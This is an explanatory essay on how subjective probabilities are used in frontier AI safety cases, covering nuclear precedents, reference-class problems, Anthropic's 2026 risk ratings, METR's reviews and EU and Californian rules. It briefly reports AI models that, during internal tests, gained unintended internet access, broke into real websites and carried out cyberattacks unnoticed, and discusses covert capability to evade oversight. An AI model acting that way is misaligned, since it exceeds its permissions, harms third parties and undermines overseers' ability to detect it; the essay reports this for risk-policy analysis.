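# Subjective probabilities in frontier AI safety cases when there are no base rates

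## What a safety case is and what a probability in it means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft in Britain have written safety cases for decades, usually for an authority that decides whether they may proceed. Since about 2024, the idea has been taken up by some developers of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) and by the British government institute that tests such models.

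Many safety cases contain probabilities. Engineers can often estimate these from records, for instance by counting how many valves of one type stuck last year. There are no past cases to count for the worst harms a frontier model might help cause, such as a biological attack that kills thousands. Any probability of such a harm therefore comes from somebody's judgement, and a regulator has to decide what to do with it.

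### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects a safety case to connect its claims to evidence through arguments. One example of a claim in *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, is that the fuel in a reactor keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in the faults the designers anticipate. The evidence might be calculations, test results or years of operating experience. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, up to the top-level claim, which is the conclusion of the whole case. ONR also expects the operator to point out where the case is optimistic, uncertain or weak.

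*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two components, scope and objectives, to a safety case's argument and evidence. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, for example that the public can reach the model only through the developer's servers and that the model has not improved by more than a set margin. The objectives define "safe enough". On this account, a developer who reports having run all the standard tests has not yet made a safety case. Someone still has to explain why passing those tests means the risk is acceptable, and the system counts as unsafe until they do.

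A typical top-level claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", has no number in it. But safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same words. So a developer who claims that a risk is acceptable is making a claim about a probability, even without giving a number.

### From British reactors to frontier AI

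In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium at Windscale caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Parliament consolidated the law in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to that year, and *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the 1965 Act. ONR still oversees sites licensed under that Act, and one licence condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

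Other industries followed, mostly after their own disasters: the chemical plant accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found a broad move from prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator writes technical rules and the operator complies, to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to show that it has met it. The goal-based approach is appealing for AI because nobody knows which rules would make a frontier model safe.

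There is not much evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues called for research on whether they do, and Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is limited, but add that most practitioners think the method works. The nuclear industry is not entirely happy with its own safety cases either. In June 2026 the regulator, ONR, merged two older guides into the current one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says that too many safety cases had become paperwork for the regulator and should go back to being practical documents that operators use.

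Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more sharply, arguing that the people who write them have borrowed the method's name and prestige but left out much of the method. A traditional safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the operator scraps the system. AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished, and the claim that it is safe to release rests on tests that found nothing dangerous. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. They also find faults in how AI safety cases are constructed. In one published template for a cyber safety case, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

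The complaint is fair about much of the published work but somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a document that the developer drafts during training and keeps updating after release. When a safety case is started matters particularly for the probabilities in it. An aerospace engineer who states a failure rate can base it on years of recorded design choices and component tests. If an AI safety case is started at the end of development, a probability in it has far less evidence behind it and depends more on the judgement of whoever supplied it.

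### A 0.1% chance of what?

Suppose a developer writes in its safety case that there is a 0.1% chance that its new model contributes, within a year, to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case in which the risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. The hypothetical developer's figure is ten thousand times higher than that threshold.

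Nobody can judge whether 0.1% is right without knowing what it is a probability of. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a forecast of "a 40 percent chance of rain", which can refer to different events. It may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It may also mean that the chance of rain is 40% at any given moment of the day, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point. Some people will take it to mean that rain will fall on 40% of the region.

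The same slippage affects AI. Gasiola and colleagues note that the chance of harm from a single interaction with a system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and over time. Put round numbers on that. Say users hold a billion conversations with the model in a year, and each conversation independently has one chance in a trillion of leading to the attack. The chance of at least one attack is then

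$$1-(1-10^{-12})^{10^{9}} \approx 0.001,$$

which is the developer's 0.1%. "One in a trillion per conversation" and "one in a thousand per year" describe the same model, and a developer could print either one truthfully.

A safety case has to state the period its probability covers and the population over which the chance accumulates, such as whether that population includes only paying customers or also people who steal the model and run it themselves. The public also faces the risk from every developer's model at once. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 0.1% risk of an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 1%.

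The event also needs a precise definition. "Contributes" might mean that the attackers once asked the model a question, or that they would have failed without it, and the second is much rarer. Someone has to decide whether an air strike by a state's armed forces counts as an attack. The conditions behind the 0.1% must be stated as well. It may assume that the safeguards hold up as well as they did in testing, which is one of the things most in doubt.

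A usable version might read, "There is a 0.1% chance that, within twelve months of release and with the safeguards in place on the release date, a non-state group uses the model in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the model." The wording is clumsy, but it is specific enough that two people who disagree about the probability have the same event in mind.

### Frequencies, beliefs and the missing base rate

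The 0.1% could be a frequency or a subjective probability. A frequency is the share of comparable cases in which the event happened, or would happen over a very long run of them. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Someone who holds a subjective probability of 0.1% for the attack thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of a thousand. Two people with different information can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake.

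In practice, people often combine the two. An insurer who wants to know how likely a house is to burn down looks up how often similar houses burned down in the past. That figure is the base rate, and the set of houses the insurer treats as similar is the reference class. The insurer then adjusts for whatever is unusual about this house.

For the attack there are several candidates for the reference class, and they do not agree.

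| Reference class | Past cases | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frontier models | No known attack of this kind | Zero, if one simply counts |
| Attacks by non-state groups since 2001, by any means | At least two killed more than 1,000 people (11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023) | About 8% a year or more, but for any such attack, with or without a model |
| Chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups | None killed 1,000; the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 | Zero, if one simply counts |
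| New general-purpose technologies in their first year | No agreed list | None |

The zeros may reflect only a lack of data. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, a strict frequentist, for whom probability is frequency, may assign probability zero to an event that has never appeared in the data. A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, starting from a prior and revising it as evidence comes in, so the estimate stays above zero even if the event has never happened. Gasiola and colleagues also point out that, under a law that lets companies assess their own risks, a company using the frequentist reading could collect little data, observe few harms and report a probability of zero. They call this sort of manoeuvre "risk hacking".

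The Bayesian route has its own soft spot, which a very old formula makes plain. Laplace's rule of succession starts from a prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely. After $n$ trials without the event, it puts the chance of the event on the next trial at

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The public has had access to modern chatbots for about four years. If a trial is a year, the rule gives 1/6, or 17%, for the next year. If a trial is the release of a model, and there have been fifty, it gives about 2% for the next release. If a trial is a conversation, and there have been a trillion across all models and will be a billion with this one in the coming year, it gives 0.1% for that year. Only the unit of counting changed between these answers, so a developer who wanted 0.1% could get it from the rule by counting conversations.

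Philosophers and statisticians call the general difficulty the reference class problem, and they disagree about whether it invalidates estimates like this one. At a minimum, the choice of class and unit is a judgement, and here that judgement almost entirely determines the estimate.

Most of the doubt in the example is epistemic uncertainty, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. Whether the model can talk a novice through the hardest step in making a weapon is a fact about the model today, and nobody has fully measured it. Chance variation, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty, is what remains when one knows that a die is fair but still cannot say how it will land. More research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a reader cannot tell from a bare "0.1%" how much of it there is. A developer who had studied the question for two years could write the same figure as one who had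 picked a number because it sounded small.

When there is no frequency to compare a subjective probability with, the usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Calibration is a property of a person or method over many forecasts, so it can hardly be judged from a single one. If the year passes without an attack, that outcome is consistent with a true risk of 0.1%, but it fits a risk of 0.001% or 5% about as well.

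### The probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

So far the 0.1% has been part of what the developer claims. A probability in a safety case can also express confidence in the method and reasoning behind a claim, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them with another weather forecast. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that the sun did not appear one time in twenty when the forecaster predicted it. The forecaster might then say that it will probably be sunny, and add 95% confidence in the forecast. The forecast is about the weather, while the 95% is about the forecaster's method and reasoning.

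In a safety case the claim corresponds to the forecast, and it may contain a probability of its own, such as 0.1% per year. Confidence in the argument is the probability that the safety case actually supports that claim: that the tests measured what the developer thinks they measured, and that nobody left out an obvious route to disaster. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that the system will be safe once deployed as a function of both,

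$$P_{dss}=f(P_c,\,P_{conf}),$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of safety stated in the claim and $P_{conf}$ is the confidence in the argument for it. They leave the function $f$ open. A developer can trade one quantity against the other. It can claim that the model poses no cyber risk whatever, so that $P_c$ is 1, and accept that few people will have much confidence in the argument. Or it can make a weaker claim, that the chance of a given amount of harm is no more than some percentage, and defend it better.

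For very small risks, confidence in the argument can matter more than the number in the claim. A 5% chance that the argument fails is fifty times the 0.1% risk it was meant to establish, so a reader judging how worried to be should probably look at the confidence first. Barrett and colleagues also calculated how quickly confidence falls as an argument gains parts. The forecaster analogy is too favourable to safety cases in one respect, because the forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts. No comparable record exists for frontier AI safety cases, so the confidence figure is usually a subjective probability as well.

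Barrett and colleagues mention a way around this that other industries use. Where a technical standard exists, as it does for car electronics, an engineer can justify a probability by showing that the product meets the standard, which defines the corresponding probabilities. Frontier AI has no such standard yet.

A safety case can make a strong claim on the basis of a weak argument, as one for a British military aircraft did. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, by Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, describes a safety case that declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers. Hardly anyone who flew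 or serviced the planes knew it existed, and 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, had never been properly addressed. He calls the result "paper safety". A reader could have found these problems by examining the argument and how people had put it together, but not from a probability in the top-level claim, however small.

### The question for a regulator

When the developer submits its 0.1% estimate, the regulator has to decide two things. The first is whether the number may count as evidence. Lawyers call this admissibility and distinguish it from weight, which is how much the evidence should move the decision-maker. The second is whether the number may settle the matter, so that the regulator approves the model if 0.1% is below some limit and refuses it if 0.1% is above. A regulator can consistently accept the number as evidence without letting it settle the matter. For example,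 it could read the estimate alongside the test results and use it to choose where to press the developer hardest. The same two decisions arise for a figure that expresses confidence in the argument.

People take roughly four positions on such numbers. Some would accept subjective estimates, because any decision to allow or forbid a model implies a view of how likely disaster is, and critics can only challenge that view if someone has stated it. Others would refuse them, because a figure like 0.1% makes a guess look like a measurement when there are no frequencies behind it. A third group would accept only numbers that show how little anyone knows, such as a range wide enough to cover the honest disagreement. The fourth would accept an estimate only if the method that produced it has done well on questions whose answers people could check.

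## How developers state risk and what regulators ask for

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document on the catastrophic risks of its own systems. The report deals with three threats: a model that deliberately tampers with an organization it works in, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and includes a model identified only as Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and had not released. For the first threat, Anthropic sets out numbered claims, sub-claims and evidence, much as in a safety case, and the claims express likelihood in words.

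### Anthropic's vocabulary

Anthropic calls the first threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Roughly, a model is misaligned if its internal computation includes something that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to what Anthropic intended. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions so narrow that testing could miss them. It counts as "unknown" if nobody has reason to think it likely exists. The argument has eight main claims.

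| Claim | What Anthropic is rating | Its term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That the models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could get around oversight unnoticed | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | That severe, pervasive misalignment exists and is unknown | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | That someone or something mitigates catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
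| 6 | The same for unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats Anthropic examined | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

The sub-claims add "somewhat unlikely" to the scale. Claim 3 rests on four of them. Anthropic judges unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and again based on its testing of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training processes, and again based on a look at how it actually trained the models. None of the four sub-claims reaches "very unlikely", the rating for Claim 3 as a whole. The stronger overall rating can be legitimate, since several independent pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. But Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its claims would fail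 if Claim 1 were false, so the pieces are probably not independent, and readers can't tell from the verbal ratings how much that matters.

Words such as "unlikely" would be more useful if each stood for a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, reserves "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10%. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists definitions from Anthropic's report. They define kinds of misalignment, such as "severe" and "known", and none of them attaches a number to "unlikely" or "low". The definition of "known" itself depends on an undefined likelihood, because misalignment counts as known when there is reason to think it *likely* exists.

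This is a little surprising, because Anthropic has set up its argument as if it were going to calculate something. As Mowshowitz recounts it, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. It divides the risk its main argument covers into three parts, one each for known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment, and then factors every part the same way:

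$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{3}P_i\times H_i\times U_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that this sort of misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz has no quarrel with the formula, which he calls an accounting identity, but he doubts that anyone can measure what goes into it.

Such a formula can give very different results when its inputs are words. For example, Anthropic thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does. One reader might take the first phrase to mean 0.1% and assume that mitigation would prevent 80% of the harm, so $P\times U$ is 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%. Another might choose 5% and 55%, which gives 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%. Both are correct readings of the English, but the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even before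 either reader estimates how bad the harm would be.

A rating of "low" also describes expected harm, which combines probability with severity, so a small harm that is fairly likely and a huge harm that is very unlikely could both earn it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for discussing both its absolute risk and its marginal risk, which is the risk its models add when other companies' models exist anyway. A regulator would need to know which of the two a rating describes, because the marginal risk can be much smaller.

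### Why "very low" became "low"

In its previous report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the corresponding risk "very low". In August it said "low".

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents in which three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Mowshowitz's account of the report is slightly different. He says Anthropic's claims would put the covered risk at very low, but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty has increased. The two accounts are consistent if the incidents made Anthropic less certain, and they would be a good reason for it. According to Mowshowitz, models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites on three occasions, and nobody at the company noticed until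 trouble at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. That delay matters because much of Anthropic's argument assumes that its staff would notice if a model were seriously misbehaving.

So the word for the risk changed, at least in part, because Anthropic had less confidence in the argument. Barrett and colleagues would keep those two quantities apart, and some invented figures show why. Suppose Anthropic's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and suppose the true chance is 10% if the analysis is badly wrong. With a 1% chance that it is badly wrong, the overall probability is

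$$0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.1\approx 0.2\%.$$

If the chance of a bad mistake rises to 10%, the overall probability becomes about 1.1%, more than five times as high as before, although the analysis's own estimate is still 0.1%. If a company published both the estimate and the chance of a bad mistake, outsiders could see which had changed. "Low" could mean that the models look more dangerous than they did in February, or that Anthropic trusts its own reasoning less. Better evidence might fix the second problem but not the first, so the two need different responses.

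Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but points out that Anthropic had little choice. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk includes this risk and cannot be smaller than it, so Anthropic could not rate the total "very low". If Anthropic had used numbers, it would have found this problem as soon as it added them up.

### METR's reviews

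METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its reviews are the closest thing to a second opinion on these ratings, but how much weight they deserve depends on what the reviewers could see.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. That agreement should provide some check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it adds little evidence about the models, since the reviewers had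 only what Anthropic had written about them.

Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese news outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had since started to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Akinai adds that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses the METR staff publish. The misalignment review had started under the older, more restrictive terms.

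METR examined the automation of AI research in more depth. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic expects trouble might start when AI doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic said its models had not reached that point, though it was less confident of this than before. METR, however, thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

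The clearest disagreement between the two organizations concerns a threshold, which is probably not a coincidence. Two parties can agree that a risk is "low" while having quite different probabilities in mind, but they are less likely to agree by accident on whether something has crossed a threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily retrace METR's reasoning. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their own work. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to put it together. A regulator who relies on METR's verdict is therefore relying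 on a judgement whose grounds are only partly public.

In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion but rejected its argument. Anthropic had said that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing among other things a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this type.

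METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. A regulator might likewise think an estimate of 0.1% is about right and still send the safety case back because it does not support that estimate.

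The headline verdicts in METR's reviews are also in words ("low", "very low", "plausible"), and none of them gives a probability of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most published safety cases concern the release of a finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

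This partly addresses the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start their safety cases when the model is already finished. It is less help in estimating how likely a disaster is. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case, which can count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

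In that procedure, people make the decision without comparing an estimate with a limit. A chief scientist who lets a run continue must think the danger is small enough, but doesn't have to say how small. This means managers can't use a figure to avoid responsibility for the decision. However, two managers who both approve may be accepting very different risks, and after an incident nobody could check what either of them had believed.

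### "More than 10%"

Some people at these companies do give numbers. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports an estimate that a senior Anthropic researcher made public after a colleague resigned over similar worries. This estimate does not necessarily contradict the company's "low".

They are about different events, though. Anthropic's report assesses models that existed in July 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that its misalignment section leaves out the risk from future models, except where current misalignment might affect them. The researcher was talking about AI in general, including future systems and those from other companies. Someone could consistently believe that today's Claude is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that AI has more than a 10% chance of eventually killing everyone. The 10% is also ambiguous, because a 10% chance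 that AI *could* kill all humans might mean a 10% chance that it does so or a 10% chance that it becomes able to.

The comparison is still awkward for Anthropic, if only because at least one of its staff is willing to put a number on something far harder to estimate than the risk from a model the company has already tested.

### The rules in Europe and California

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer describes scenarios in which the model leads to serious harm, models how each would unfold, and estimates the probability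 and severity of the harm. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision.

Developers who sign the Code must therefore produce an estimate, but it does not have to be a number. The Code allows quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates. Its examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. Developers can also pair a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Anthropic's vocabulary and the hypothetical developer's 0.1% would probably both be acceptable as formats.

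The Code specifies the form of a company's criteria for acceptable risk but lets the company set the level. Normally the company defines a series of risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for the limits of its evidence. The tiers must be defined by what the model can do, and they *may* also take account of risk estimates. A developer can therefore estimate the probability of a catastrophe because the Code requires it, and then approve the model because it has not reached some capability, without the probability visibly affecting the decision.

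Companies that set their own risk thresholds can also change them. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic changed its thresholds for two of the three threats in its report. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research harder to parse but acceptable. He finds the biological weapons threshold narrower than before, since it now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He does not object to every loosening of a threshold, but he worries that companies will loosen one when a model they want to release has just crossed it.

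California asks for less estimation and more disclosure. SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not how probable it must be to count as "material".

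*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own methods of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies say. The law's main purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be.

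SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This provision might matter most for subjective probabilities. A developer that published 0.1% while its own experts thought 5% would face legal trouble. It would be much harder to show that "low" was misleading, so a cautious lawyer may well advise against publishing a number.

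Something similar may happen to the frameworks, because a company that has to obey its published framework has a reason to promise little in it. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and keeps the practices that go beyond the law in an older document. The newer framework covers models OpenAI has released but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls this framework a weaker alternative that doesn't bind the company to anything on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that the company needs the flexibility.

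### Washington, London and the missing limit

The American federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until they are published, it is unclear whether an auditor will examine a company's estimate of catastrophic risk or only confirm that the company followed its own procedures.

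In *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (November 2026), a British House of Commons committee addressed acceptable risk and the evidence developers should provide before release. Select committees can make recommendations to the government but cannot impose duties on companies.

Of these instruments, only the European Code clearly requires a probability estimate, and neither it nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability. The limit of one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues used was an illustration in a research paper. Without a common limit, a good estimate may not help much. For example, one developer could estimate a 0.1% annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people and set its own limit at 1%. A second could use the same method to estimate a 0.01% chance of the same event, but set its limit at 0.001%. The first developer could then release its model while the second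 could not, even though the second model's estimated risk is ten times lower.

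## The case for accepting subjective estimates

People who would accept the developer's 0.1% argue that a probability does not have to come from counting. They would say this to a regulator who objected that the number is not really a probability because nobody counted anything to get it. The theory behind their argument dates from the 1920s.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that people's bets can measure their beliefs. Someone who would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow believes to a degree of 30% that it will rain. This requires no record of similar days, but the person's bets must be consistent with one another. Ramsey pointed out that anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning better" and lose money whatever happened.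 Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Suppose an analyst is thinking about the first catastrophe that an AI model contributes to next year, if there is one. The analyst gives a 0.2% chance that it happens and is a biological attack, a 0.3% chance that it happens and is a cyberattack, and a 0.4% chance that it happens and is one or the other. If a ticket on each of these outcomes pays $1,000 when the outcome occurs, the analyst's fair prices are $2, $3 and $4. A bookmaker sells the analyst the first two tickets for $5 and buys the third from the analyst for $4. If either kind of attack comes first, the analyst collects $1,000 on one ticket and owes $1,000 on another. If neither does, no ticket pays. The analyst loses $1 in every case, and can avoid a guaranteed loss only by pricing the third ticket at the sum of the first two.

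Inconsistent probabilities are a problem even if nobody bets on them, because the analyst has put two different values on the same thing. A company would make this mistake if it rated its total risk lower than one of the risks that make up the total.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 the general result that a person's betting prices rule out a guaranteed loss exactly when they obey the rules of probability. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage based the argument on ordinary choices instead of bets. One of his conditions is that someone who would choose A over B if it rains, and also if it stays dry, should choose A over B without knowing the weather. Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet this and a few similar conditions chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome,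 then picked the action with the highest expected value. His version suits regulators better than Ramsey's because their job is to make decisions, and they rarely bet.

Beliefs are "coherent" if they obey the rules of probability. A developer who gives a 0.1% chance of an attack and a 99.9% chance of no attack is coherent, and so is a critic who says 60% and 40%. Coherence does not make either of them accurate or well calibrated. A developer could invent the 0.1% and then make every other number in the safety case consistent with it. The 0.1% still counts as a probability, despite the objection that it isn't one, because it obeys the same mathematics as a frequency. A regulator can therefore combine it with other probabilities, revise it when evidence arrives and check whether it contradicts the developer's other estimates.

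The Dutch book argument also assumes that the analyst will trade at every stated price. A real analyst could decline to bet, but a regulator who receives an application has to decide on it.

### Decisions imply probabilities

A regulator can approve the model, refuse it or ask for six more months of tests, and each of these has consequences. Suppose that releasing the model would bring the public benefits worth $B$ in a year, and that an attack would do harm worth $H$. If $p$ is the probability of the attack, approval has the better expected outcome only when

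$$p\times H<B,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{B}{H}.$$

If the benefits are $50 million and the harm is $10 billion (1,000 deaths at $10 million each), the break-even probability is 0.5%. An official who approves is acting as if the chance of an attack were below 0.5%, and one who refuses, as if it were above. If the official writes down 0.1%, a critic who believes 2% can see that they disagree about the probability and not about the value of a life, which the critic would otherwise have to guess.

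This argument proves a little less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The decision shows only whether the official puts the chance of an attack above or below 0.5%, and only if the official was weighing harms against benefits. Someone who rejects a model because the developer's tests were sloppy may be applying a standard of proof without having any view about that chance. But somebody had to decide how strict that standard should be, and it's hard to see how they could do so sensibly without some idea of how likely and how bad the harm is.

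Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Applying this principle requires at least a rough estimate of the probability. Price accepts that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to derive them from qualitative assessments. But he sees no alternative to using such rough estimates when a choice can't be avoided.

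His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours that a launch would be too dangerous, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management later told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had nearly enough launches to calculate a frequency. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' rough judgement was close and management's figure was far too optimistic. Management's figure did not prevent the disaster, but if the two groups had compared their numbers before the launch, they would have had to explain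 a thousandfold disagreement.

One objection to Price's principle is that it would forbid almost everything, because anyone can describe a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to matter. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that experts who worry about AI are not claiming tiny probabilities. His reply depends on subjective estimates, but so does the objection, since anyone who dismisses a risk as tiny has also estimated it.

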